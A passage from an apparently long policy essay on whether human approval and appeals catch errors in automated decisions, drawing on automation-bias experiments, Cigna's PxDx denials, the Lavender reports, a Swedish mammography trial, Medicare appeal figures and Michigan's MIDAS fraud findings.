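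Appeals alone give a distorted picture of a system's errors. Suppose the platform suspends 1,000 couriers, 60 appeal and 30 win. The 50 per cent overturn rate is no guide to how many of the 1,000 suspensions were wrong. To estimate that, the platform has to investigate a random sample of the 940 that nobody contested. If 5 per cent of the sample prove to be mistakes, then probably about 47 of the 940 were wrong, which makes about 77 wrongful suspensions in all. Investigating a sample of couriers with low scores would also turn up some of the thieves the model missed.

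Somebody with authority must then read the results. Australia's welfare department had hundreds of tribunal rulings against it, so the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that officials identify the decisions that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior staff's attention. It also wanted the tribunal's successor to publish such decisions. The new Administrative Review Tribunal, which opened in October 2024, must publish rulings that involve a significant conclusion of law. A department could still ignore a tribunal member's reasoning, but journalists and other claimants could now read it. The government has also carried out the recommendations on how departments prepare budget proposals and answer the Ombudsman, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

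## Do people who must approve each decision catch the machine's errors?

A rule that a person must decide first helps Marek only if the analyst who opens his file notices the machine's mistake. Green concluded in 2022 that people mostly cannot do this reliably, and much of the later evidence supports this. But in some recent experiments trained people seldom followed bad advice, and Swedish radiologists found more cancers with an AI system than without one. They worked under very different conditions from the doctors at an American insurer who reportedly spent about a second on each refusal.

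### Why people defer to the machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) finds that it leads to two kinds of mistake. People make errors of commission when they follow bad advice, as the analyst does if she confirms Marek's suspension. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, as she does if she overlooks the courier who steals one order a week and scores 0.40.

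Even a diligent analyst may defer to a machine that is usually right. Suppose she is as accurate as the reviewer in the appeals example, who recognises 80 per cent of innocent couriers and mistakes 10 per cent of thieves for innocent. Among 100 couriers above the threshold, 95 of whom are stealing, she would disagree with the machine about 13 or 14 and be right in four of those cases. If a better model flags 100 couriers and only one is innocent, she would still disagree about 11 times, but on average she would be right less than once.

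To be right as often as possible, she should therefore ignore most of her doubts, and more of them as the model improves. Better evidence would change this. If telephoning the customers cut her mistakes about thieves from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, she would be right in about four of every five disagreements with the original model.

A heavy caseload and little time make it more tempting to defer to the machine. Every check takes effort, and if the model is good, the reviewer nearly always ends up agreeing with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they thought well of AI. An analyst with forty files left at four o'clock is in a similar position if confirming a suspension takes one click and clearing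 a courier takes a written explanation.

She may also worry about being blamed if she clears a courier who goes on stealing. If she confirms a wrongful suspension, she can point to the score. Some evidence of this comes from Kentucky's bail courts, where judges made lenient decisions about 50 per cent more often in borderline cases when an algorithm recommended leniency. One likely reason is that they could blame the recommendation if the defendant later committed a violent crime.

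### What the experiments found

Green had tested human checks himself before he reviewed the policies that depend on them. In the experiments for Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), 1,156 people recruited online estimated the chance that criminal defendants would be rearrested or miss a court date before trial, and 732 estimated the chance that loan applicants would default. Each person read 40 short profiles and could earn up to $2 extra for accurate estimates. Some worked alone, while others also saw a computer's risk score in one of five formats.

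Seeing the score usually improved people's estimates, but in the bail cases they still did worse than the tool, averaging 0.768 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.803 for the tool. No format led people to rely on the tool more when it was accurate and less when it was not. The most successful format made people write down their own estimate before seeing the score and then let them revise it. Telling people the true outcome after each case did not reliably help.

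The participants were laypeople paid a few dollars, and the tool they used was mediocre. Given one defendant who would break the terms of release and one who would not, it rated the first as the higher risk about two times in three.

In a second experiment, reported in Green and Chen's *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2020), 2,140 laypeople made decisions as well as predictions. A bail decision has to balance the risk of releasing someone against the person's liberty, and the score measures only the risk. Participants predicted more accurately with the score, but they also gave risk a different weight. This widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9 per cent in the bail cases and cut aid by 8.3 per cent in a simulated government loan programme. If officials react the same way, the software will change how they weigh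 competing aims even when the law reserves the decision to them.

The broadest evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a scale on which 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. But they did worse, by 0.23, than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. In tasks that required choosing between fixed options, they did worse by 0.27.

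The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One of the pooled studies used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine.

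That finding counts against required approval, because organisations mostly buy a model when it outperforms their staff. Marek's platform would then resemble the hotel review case. Showing the analyst an explanation or a confidence level may not help much either, since neither made a significant difference across the experiments.

A check can still be worth having when it lowers overall accuracy. The original model alone is right about 95 of the 100 flagged couriers. When the analyst who acts on her own judgement checks its flags, four innocent couriers keep work they would have lost, but nine or ten thieves are also cleared, so accuracy falls to about 90 per cent. Anyone who thinks suspending an innocent courier is more than about two and a half times as bad as leaving a thief at work should still want her to check.

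### Experts and familiar tasks

Recent studies suggest that training reduces automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice 9.0 per cent of the time, and the cadets did so 3.9 per cent of the time. The experiment tested only errors of commission, so it does not show whether the cadets would have noticed something the AI had missed.

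Experts can also be misled by a machine's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. Their estimates were judged by whether they fell on the correct side of 25 per cent. In 560 assessments with advice, the experts changed their answer to match the AI 67 times. The advice corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and led them to abandon a right answer in the other 38.

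Those 38 cases are about 7 per cent of all the assessments. The total includes cases in which the AI was right, so when the experts received bad advice, they probably gave way to it more than 7 per cent of the time. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate, so counting an analyst's mistakes may understate the harm of hurrying her.

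Whether people catch the machine's errors seems to depend on the type of task as well as the person. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work. Many of the others used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answer. A fraud analyst has an expert's experience, but if her employer counts files per hour, she has a similar incentive to hurry.

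Overriding the machine does not necessarily correct its errors either. Bail judges in one large American city often departed from an algorithm's recommendation. About nine in ten did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The remaining judges beat the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of relevant information it did not have. A platform that simply told its analysts to reject more suspensions might get more errors of both kinds.

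### Approval in seconds

All these experiments gave people a chance to look at the case, but some organisations reportedly have not. Before California passed SB 1120, many American states already required an insurer's doctor to review a refusal on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, working with the news outlet The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

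Former employees said that a program called PxDx checked each claim's treatment against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and that doctors then signed denials of the mismatched claims in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty took ten seconds. Company records showed that another doctor had refused 121,000 claims in two months. Reviewing that many would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each and more than 20,000 hours at ten minutes each.

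Cigna (2023) called such reports misrepresentations. It said that PxDx was simple software, not AI or an algorithm, that it covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that its refusals were less than 1 per cent of all claims. It also said that nobody went without care, because patients had already received the treatment, and that most paid nothing extra. Cigna had earlier told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Its public statement gave no figure for how long the doctors spent examining claims.

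ProPublica did not establish how many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong, and a comparison of codes may be right most of the time. But if the average of 1.2 seconds is accurate, the doctors had almost no chance of finding the wrong ones. Cigna refused to pay for one patient's $350 blood test, which had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although the patient's own doctor had used the test to discover it. An outside reviewer read the patient's medical record and found the test necessary.

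Patients sued, and in March 2025 a judge let part of the case go ahead. Judges at this stage assume that the allegations are true. On that assumption, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) treats the software as the decision-maker and says that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee it. Cigna had argued that it kept its plans' promise of a decision by a medical director because directors used the program. The judge replied that this would let an algorithm decide as long as a director "pushes the button", Courthouse News reports. The allegations have not yet been proved, and the two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

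Similar reports about Israel's army concern decisions to kill. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without having to examine the intelligence behind them. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and said officers spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was male.

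According to the same report, as cited by Fortune (2024), the list at one point held as many as 37,000 people, and officers knew the system was only about 90 per cent accurate. If both figures are right, the list wrongly named about 3,700 people. Checking that a target was male would have caught the errors where the system named a woman, but not those where it named the wrong man.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their accounts.

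Both accounts could be partly true, because the denial relies on what the directives say and the sources were describing what officers did. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by RUSI, a London defence institute, attributes the reported haste to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to produce targets, and fatigue. The pressure grows with the machine's output. According to +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, the army's systems generated more targets in a day than its staff could produce in a year. Unless an army adds reviewers as fast as its systems add targets, each target gets less attention.

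### Quasi-automation and the moral crumple zone

In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), Ben Wagner used the term *quasi-automation* for otherwise automated systems that include people only to rubber-stamp the output. His examples were self-driving cars, border searches based on passenger records, and the removal of posts from social media. He was especially concerned about a gap in the law, because rules on automated decisions may stop applying once a person takes part, while rules on human decisions assume that the person had real control.

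Organisations can benefit from that gap. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that a company can say its system has a "human in the loop" without explaining what the human does. The SCHUFA ruling narrows the gap, but someone has to bring a case and prove that the score had already determined the decision.

The person who approves a decision may also take the blame when it goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of Elish's examples is the Air France jet that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Public accounts focused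 on the pilots' mistakes, although years of automated flight had left them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

Elish's idea complicates the argument that a prior human decision gives people somebody to hold responsible. Cigna's refusal letters carried a doctor's signature, but if the reports are right, the doctor had not read the file. The patient therefore had no medical judgement to complain about, and the letter did not name the executives who designed the process.

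### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that people can keep a decision and work well with AI comes from breast cancer screening. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results of a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas on the riskier ones. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. In both groups, radiologists decided which women to call back for further tests.

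Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and did not increase false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, though this difference could be due to chance. In interim results, AI had also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

The trial is only indirect evidence that people catch a machine's errors. It compared two ways of running a screening programme and did not count how often radiologists rejected a wrong output. Much of the gain may also have come from the AI drawing attention to cancers that people would have missed. But the radiologists did not simply accept the AI's output, since they called back only a fraction of the women with the highest scores.

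Radiologists' work differs from the fraud desk's in ways that probably matter. A radiologist has the whole image and could decide whether the woman may have cancer without the score, and she does not have to start from the machine's answer. Marek's analyst has only the GPS trace, and more time with it would not help her.

The clinic also finds out about many of its mistakes. Further tests show within weeks whether a woman who was called back has cancer, and some missed cancers appear before the next screening. A platform that wrongly suspends Marek doesn't learn of its mistake if he leaves for a competitor. Green and Chen's participants did not improve when they learned the outcomes, but they judged only 40 cases, and the outcomes depended partly on luck. The rearrest of a defendant with an estimated 30 per cent risk does not prove the estimate wrong, while a biopsy shows much more clearly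 whether the clinic made a mistake.

Radiologists find most cancers in screening even though fewer than one in a hundred of the women screened has cancer, so people can catch errors even when they are rare. The AI in the trial also had a limited job, sorting the images and marking suspicious areas. Of the more than 100 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, only three gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Those three showed a small average gain over the better of people or AI working alone, but it was not statistically significant.

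### What would make the approval count

People who must approve each decision are most likely to change outcomes when they can see evidence that might prove the machine wrong. In Marek's case, the platform would have to ask for his side before the suspension or let the analyst telephone the customer. She would also need enough time to use that evidence, and the platform can work out how much only by measuring how long a proper check takes. Making her record a view before she sees the score should also help. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance, and Green and Chen's best format also had people decide first. However, she would then have to work through every file, including the 95 on which the machine is right.

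Reviewers must also be able to override the machine without hurting their careers, even when they have speed targets to meet. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that they have no real authority otherwise. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. A doctor who opened every file would have had the legal power to pay a claim, but her score would have been among the worst in the department.

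The same work recommends training reviewers on cases where the organisation knows the model's answer is wrong. Marek's platform could keep testing its analysts after training by mixing such cases into their normal queue. That would distinguish an analyst who reads the files from one who copies an accurate model, which her rate of agreement with the model cannot do.

The laws secure only some of this. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, and to disregard, override or reverse that output. But someone can know about automation bias and still defer, especially with forty files left to review. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the article into practical questions for recruiters, such as whether overseers can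 change a ranking outside a few predefined exceptions, and whether their disagreements lead to changes in the system.

Among the rules that require a person to decide before the act, SB 1120 comes closest to securing independent evidence. SB 947 imposes a duty to corroborate but does not require independent evidence. Colorado defines review more fully, but its definition applies only after the machine has decided.

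These laws and the Platform Work Directive do not set a minimum time for reviewing a file, require reviewers to form a view before seeing the machine's answer, or require organisations to measure how many wrong outputs their reviewers catch. Until a regulator asks for that figure, Marek's platform can lawfully have an analyst review every suspension before it takes effect without finding out whether she would have cleared him.

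## Do people who are wronged appeal, and what does review change?

When review happens only on request, the platform looks at Marek's suspension again only if he asks. He has to know that the platform made a decision, learn enough about the reason to answer it, and contest it. A reviewer then has to lift the suspension. Losses compound over these four steps, so if four out of five wronged couriers who reached each step got past it, only about 41 in every 100 would get their accounts back.

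Published figures mostly cover the last two steps, appeals and reversals. Organisations have no record of people who never learned they had something to contest.

### Refusals by Medicare insurers

Some of the best figures come from Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the American health insurance scheme for mainly older people. In 2024 its insurers decided 52.8 million requests for prior authorization and refused 4.1 million of them, or 7.7 per cent, wholly or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers overturned 80.7 per cent of those appealed, at least in part.

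These percentages imply about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals. About 3.6 million refusals stood because nobody appealed.

In 2025, the six largest insurers refused 12 per cent of non-urgent requests and overturned 67 per cent of the refusals that people appealed, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so no appeal rate is available for that year. KFF's averages are weighted by enrolment, so the apparent fall in the overturn rate from 80.7 per cent may be due to the method.

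Patients and doctors choose which refusals to appeal, and they probably choose the ones they expect to win, as Shavell's model of appeals predicts. The reversal rate therefore does not show that the insurers were wrong about four in five of all their refusals. KFF adds that some refusals may have been reversed only because the first request lacked the right documents. In those cases the insurer may have been right to refuse based on the documents it had, although the patient still had to wait.

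Even if every appeal reached the correct result, appeals would show only that 9.3 per cent of all refusals were wrong and 2.2 per cent were right. The other 88.5 per cent were not contested, so the true share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 9 to 98 per cent. If one in five of the uncontested refusals was wrong, that would be about 730,000 mistakes, nearly twice as many as the appeals corrected.

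Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, shows that the appeal rate can be a poor guide to the success rate. In 2022, people appealed 19.6 per cent of refusals of non-emergency ambulance transport and won 26.3 per cent of those appeals. For medical equipment such as powered wheelchairs, they appealed only 1.5 per cent of refusals but won 63.9 per cent of those appeals. The decisions on equipment may have been worse, or perhaps only people with very strong cases appealed.

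A high overturn rate shows that an appeal is worth making. In Medicare Advantage, the appeal rate rose from 7.5 per cent in 2019 to 11.5 per cent in 2024, and insurers still overturned more than 80 per cent of contested refusals every year. The additional appeals seem to have been about as strong as the earlier ones, even though such good odds would be expected to attract weaker appeals and lower the overturn rate. This suggests that many people with good cases were still not appealing, although changes in what the insurers refused could also explain it.

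Not all these refusals were automated. KFF mentions that insurers use AI to review requests but gives no figure for how often, and a professional must review a refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. The figures are therefore better evidence about appeals than about automated decisions. They also show that human review before a refusal does not remove the need for an appeal, since insurers reversed hundreds of thousands of refusals in a system that already required such review for many of them.

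### Complaints to online platforms

Contesting a decision is much easier on a social network. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms of every size to give reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account. Except on small platforms, users then have at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform may remove a post automatically, but a person must be involved in deciding the complaint.

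According to the European Commission, users had contested about 165 million decisions in this way by early 2026, and platforms had reversed about 50 million (30 per cent). A complaint may take only a few taps on a phone, so people with weak cases complain too. This means the reversal rate doesn't show that platforms make fewer mistakes than insurers. Platforms record billions of moderation decisions a year in a public database, so users contest only a small share. Many of the recorded decisions concern product listings or spam, which few people would bother to defend.

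Users can also go to an independent dispute body, either directly or after the platform has rejected their complaint. The Commission says that in the first half of 2025 these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. The platforms do not have to comply with these rulings. Users who go to an outside body are an even more selected group than those who complain to the platform, so 52 per cent is no better as an estimate of how often platforms are wrong.

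### Michigan's fraud findings

To find out how many uncontested decisions are wrong, someone has to re-examine them. Michigan did this after the failure of MIDAS, the program that flagged unemployed people for fraud.

The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the program in October 2013 and laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators, as Gilman recounts in *Code and Consequences* (2026). MIDAS compared people's claims with their employers' wage records and made the same kind of error as Robodebt. It spread a quarter's wages evenly over 13 weeks, so someone who lost her job partway through the quarter and truthfully claimed benefits for the remaining weeks appeared to have hidden earnings.

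The program then posted a questionnaire to her online account and gave her ten days to reply. If she didn't reply, or if she chose certain answers, it found that she had committed fraud, with no person involved at any step. The agency demanded that she repay the benefits, plus penalties of up to four times the amount. The penalties it collected rose from $3 million to $69 million a year.

People could appeal within 30 days, but many never had a real chance to. MIDAS searched back six years, so the agency accused people who had long since found work and stopped looking at their benefit accounts. According to the claimants' lawsuit, the agency did not phone, write or email to tell them about the questionnaire. It often sent the later demand for repayment to an old address, and the demand did not state the facts behind the finding. Most people learned of the finding only after the 30 days had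 passed. The agency left more than 90 per cent of calls to its help line unanswered.

The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015, under pressure from the federal government, a lawsuit and the press. It then reviewed its old cases. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

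| Fraud findings, October 2013 to August 2015 | Cases | Share reversed in the later review |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved on appeal | 4,955 | not part of the review |
| Never appealed, made by computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Never appealed, referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Only about 7 per cent of the cases were resolved on appeal. In the 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed, the agency reversed about 44,000 fraud findings, or 70 per cent. Even if every appeal had succeeded, about nine in ten of the mistaken findings would have gone unappealed.

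The better-known figure of 93 per cent comes from the first stage of the review, when the state had examined 22,427 of the computer's findings and overturned 20,965 (Associated Press, 2017). The rate fell to 85 per cent once the agency had examined all of the computer's findings.

In this case, the results of appeals were a fair indication of how bad the system was. *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), published by the trade publication Open Minds, reports a 2016 state audit in which only 8 per cent of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. Findings that nobody appealed held up only slightly more often. But without the review, the agency could have argued that most people who did not appeal were guilty.

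A reversal did not always mean that the person had been entitled to the money. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, most of the people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they were not due but had not meant to deceive anyone. Three months earlier, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) had attributed 72 per cent of the reversals in the batch then under review to averaged wages. The state reversed those cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers were often reluctant to supply one. Some of those people may also have been overpaid, but the computer had issued fraud findings against them without evidence of intent.

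### Two people who did appeal

In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910, and he protested online in time. The hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015 while the protest was still unresolved. He filed a class action on 9 September. Three weeks later the agency declared its findings "null and void", and it then returned his money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

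Teddy Broe did not know there was anything to appeal because the agency had sent its messages to an online account he no longer used. He found out and wrote to the agency in April 2015. The agency took his tax refunds the next month and rejected his appeal as late. It later reconsidered and ruled in his favour in November.

Both men eventually got the right result, but they lost money while they waited because appealing did not, in practice, suspend the decisions against them. Michigan has since faced the same complaint in a separate case and agreed to pay $55 million to people it had ordered to repay benefits before it dealt with their protests or appeals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024).

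### What the courts held and what the state paid

The courts disagreed about how much the right to appeal had protected people. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed claimants to sue agency officials, holding that the right to a hearing before the state takes someone's property was already clearly established. At that stage, the judges had to assume that the claimants' account was true.

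Four years later, only four claimants and two supervisors remained in that part of the case, and the Sixth Circuit ruled for the supervisors in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The state had sent these claimants notices and given them 30 days to appeal, and it took their money only months or years later. No earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful. The court did not decide whether the notices were good enough, and whether they had arrived was not at issue in the appeal.

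Michigan's own Supreme Court was more generous, holding by four votes to three in 2022 that people could claim damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process, because no other adequate remedy existed. The agency had already returned everything it took from Bauserman and Broe, so limiting them to a refund would have left them uncompensated for the months they went without the money. Two of the three dissenters argued that only the legislature could create such a claim. The third would have kept an older test that weighs several factors, and concluded that damages were not available under it in this case.

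That ruling led to a $20 million settlement, which a judge finally approved in January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued. Bloomberg Law's *Triple Payouts Approved for Jobless Claims Stripped by Faulty AI* (2024) reports that it will compensate more than 3,000 people, an average of at most about $6,700 each before legal costs. The agency estimated that computer errors had led to false accusations against about 40,000 people, but the settlement covers only those who had to pay, or lost a tax refund, without a chance to be heard, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023).

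The state had also promised $20.8 million in refunds in 2017, and two of the contractors behind MIDAS later paid a combined $180,000. Gilman describes losses that these payments did not cover, including broken marriages, lost homes, and job applications that failed because a fraud finding appeared in a background check. Her article gives two figures for bankruptcies, more than 1,000 and more than 11,000.

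### What a person needs to know to object

Broe appealed late because he hadn't learned of the decision in time. Many people who do learn of a decision get stuck because they can't tell what they would have to disprove.

A woman in Austria, whom the courts call CK, wanted a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The operator refused because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so she had reason to suspect a mistake. The agency told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this explanation was not enough. The authority responsible for enforcing the ruling then rejected her application to have it enforced, even though the agency had told her nothing more.

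CK went back to court, and the judges asked an expert what she would need. Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) lists his answers:

- the personal data that went into the score
- the formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different people receive the same value

He also wanted the agency to disclose scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The first four items would let CK recalculate her score. The comparison would let her check whether the agency had used that formula, since a company can give a clear but false explanation.

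The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach in *Automated credit assessment* (February 2025). It held that a company must explain the procedure it actually applied so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to a regulator or court, which decides what she may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

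This would help Marek a good deal. If the platform told him that his score would have been 0.30 had his phone been within 50 metres of the door, he would know that the GPS position was the problem and could send his photograph. The explanation works because he can compare the GPS position with where he actually stood, which the platform doesn't know.

CK has no such fact if the agency used her correct age and address but gave them unreasonable weight. To challenge the weights, she would need to know how well they predict whether people pay their bills, and she could not learn that from an explanation of her own score. A regulator who sees the withheld material could investigate, but most people who are refused a phone contract will not spend more than five years to reach that stage.

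Experiments also suggest that an explanation may not make errors easy to see. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants saw how the model worked, while others saw only its estimate. When the estimate for an unusual apartment was badly wrong, those who could see how the model worked were worse at correcting it, apparently because they had too much information to take in. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues showed participants which parts of a picture an image classifier had relied on. The participants mostly judged the classifier by whether its answers looked right, and often failed to notice that it was defective.

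None of these participants was contesting a decision about themselves. Somebody in Marek's position would know more about the facts and study the explanation more closely. The results raise more concern about the reviewer, who, like the participants, judges somebody else's case.

### Whether the reviewer defers to the machine

An appeal changes nothing if the reviewer just accepts the machine's answer. Most experiments on automation bias test people making a first decision, but a person hearing an appeal also has the appellant's side of the case. Michigan's Talent Investment Agency noted that appeal hearings often bring out facts the agency had not received.

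Without such evidence, Michigan's own staff did much worse. MIDAS passed more than 22,000 of the uncontested cases to an investigator, and the later review reversed 44 per cent of those fraud findings. Deference to the computer may not fully explain this, because an investigator who accepted averaged wages as proof of hidden earnings would have reached the same finding even when working independently. In May 2017 the agency said that the federal Labor Department had since disallowed the practice.

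Reviewers also seem to overturn more refusals when somebody else will check their work. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The privately managed part of Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, has no such automatic check, and neither do the insurance marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act. In 2025, insurers overturned 67 per cent of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent in Medicaid and 43 per cent in the marketplaces. Federal inspectors, cited by KFF, suggest that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare insurers look at their refusals more carefully. The gap may also have other causes, since the three groups differ in their patients and in the treatments those patients request.

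Independent reviewers can also come under pressure. Administrative law judges heard the Michigan appeals, and one wrote that the agency's evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter". Gilman cites a newspaper investigation that found agency managers complained repeatedly to a senior official of the hearing system, who pressured judges he considered too critical.

Marek's platform could measure how much its reviewers defer to the fraud score. It could give them 200 old appeals from couriers it knows to be innocent and show the score in half of them. If reviewers restored 80 of the 100 accounts without the score and only 60 of the 100 with it, seeing the score would have led them to reject 20 more innocent couriers. The platform could then hide the score from reviewers at first.

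### Errors that nobody appeals

Even a perfect reviewer sees only the errors that people appeal. Medicare Advantage insurers approved 48.7 million requests in full in 2024. Some of those approvals were probably for scans or operations that patients did not need, but neither the patients nor the doctors who ordered them had reason to appeal.

Wrongful grants can be costly. During the pandemic, criminals used stolen identities and automated programs to claim unemployment benefits in several American states at once. Gilman cites a federal estimate that fraud accounted for $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15 per cent of all unemployment benefits paid in that period. Criminals who receive the money do not ask for a review. The person whose identity they stole might, but she may not know about the claim until she applies for benefits herself.

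People harmed by a decision about somebody else usually have no right to contest it either. If Marek's platform clears the courier who steals one meal a week, customers can ask for their money back, but they cannot appeal the courier's score. The Digital Services Act is a useful exception. Someone who reports a post as illegal can complain if the platform leaves it up, and the platform must handle that complaint under the same rules as one from the post's author. This brings some wrongful grants to a reviewer's attention, but it does not help someone defamed in a private group she cannot see.

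An organisation that learns about its mistakes only from appeals may therefore correct them in the wrong direction. Suppose the platform responds to a run of successful appeals by raising its threshold for suspension from 0.90 to 0.95. Appeals fall, and the managers conclude that the system has improved. Some innocent couriers have kept their accounts, but so has every thief who scores between 0.90 and 0.95, and the managers cannot learn from appeals how many there are. Appeals would also have fallen if the platform had made the appeal button too hard to find.

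## What happens to each form as the number of decisions grows?

A platform that suspends ten couriers a week can have somebody read every file and hear every appeal. At a million decisions a year, staff time runs short. Requiring a human decision before the act spreads that time across every case, while review on appeal concentrates it on the cases people contest. A small model helps compare the errors each form leaves. Its numbers are illustrative because measured catch rates and appeal rates vary too much between settings to give general values.

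### A million decisions

Let a machine make *N* decisions a year, of which a share *e* are wrongful refusals. For now, assume that it makes no other kind of mistake. Under a prior human decision, a person checks every output. She catches a share *d* of the wrongful refusals, but she also changes a share *a* of the correct outputs into wrong ones. The number of errors left is

*N* × [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*a*].

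Under review on request, a share *q* of the wronged people appeal, and the reviewer puts right a share *s* of those cases. That leaves

*N* × *e*(1 − *qs*).

If the person who checks everything never spoils a correct output, *a* is zero, and a prior human decision leaves fewer errors whenever *d* is greater than *qs*. This condition is often easy to meet. If 12 per cent of wronged people appeal and 80 per cent of them win, appeals correct only 9.6 per cent of the errors, and even a fairly careless checker might catch more than that.

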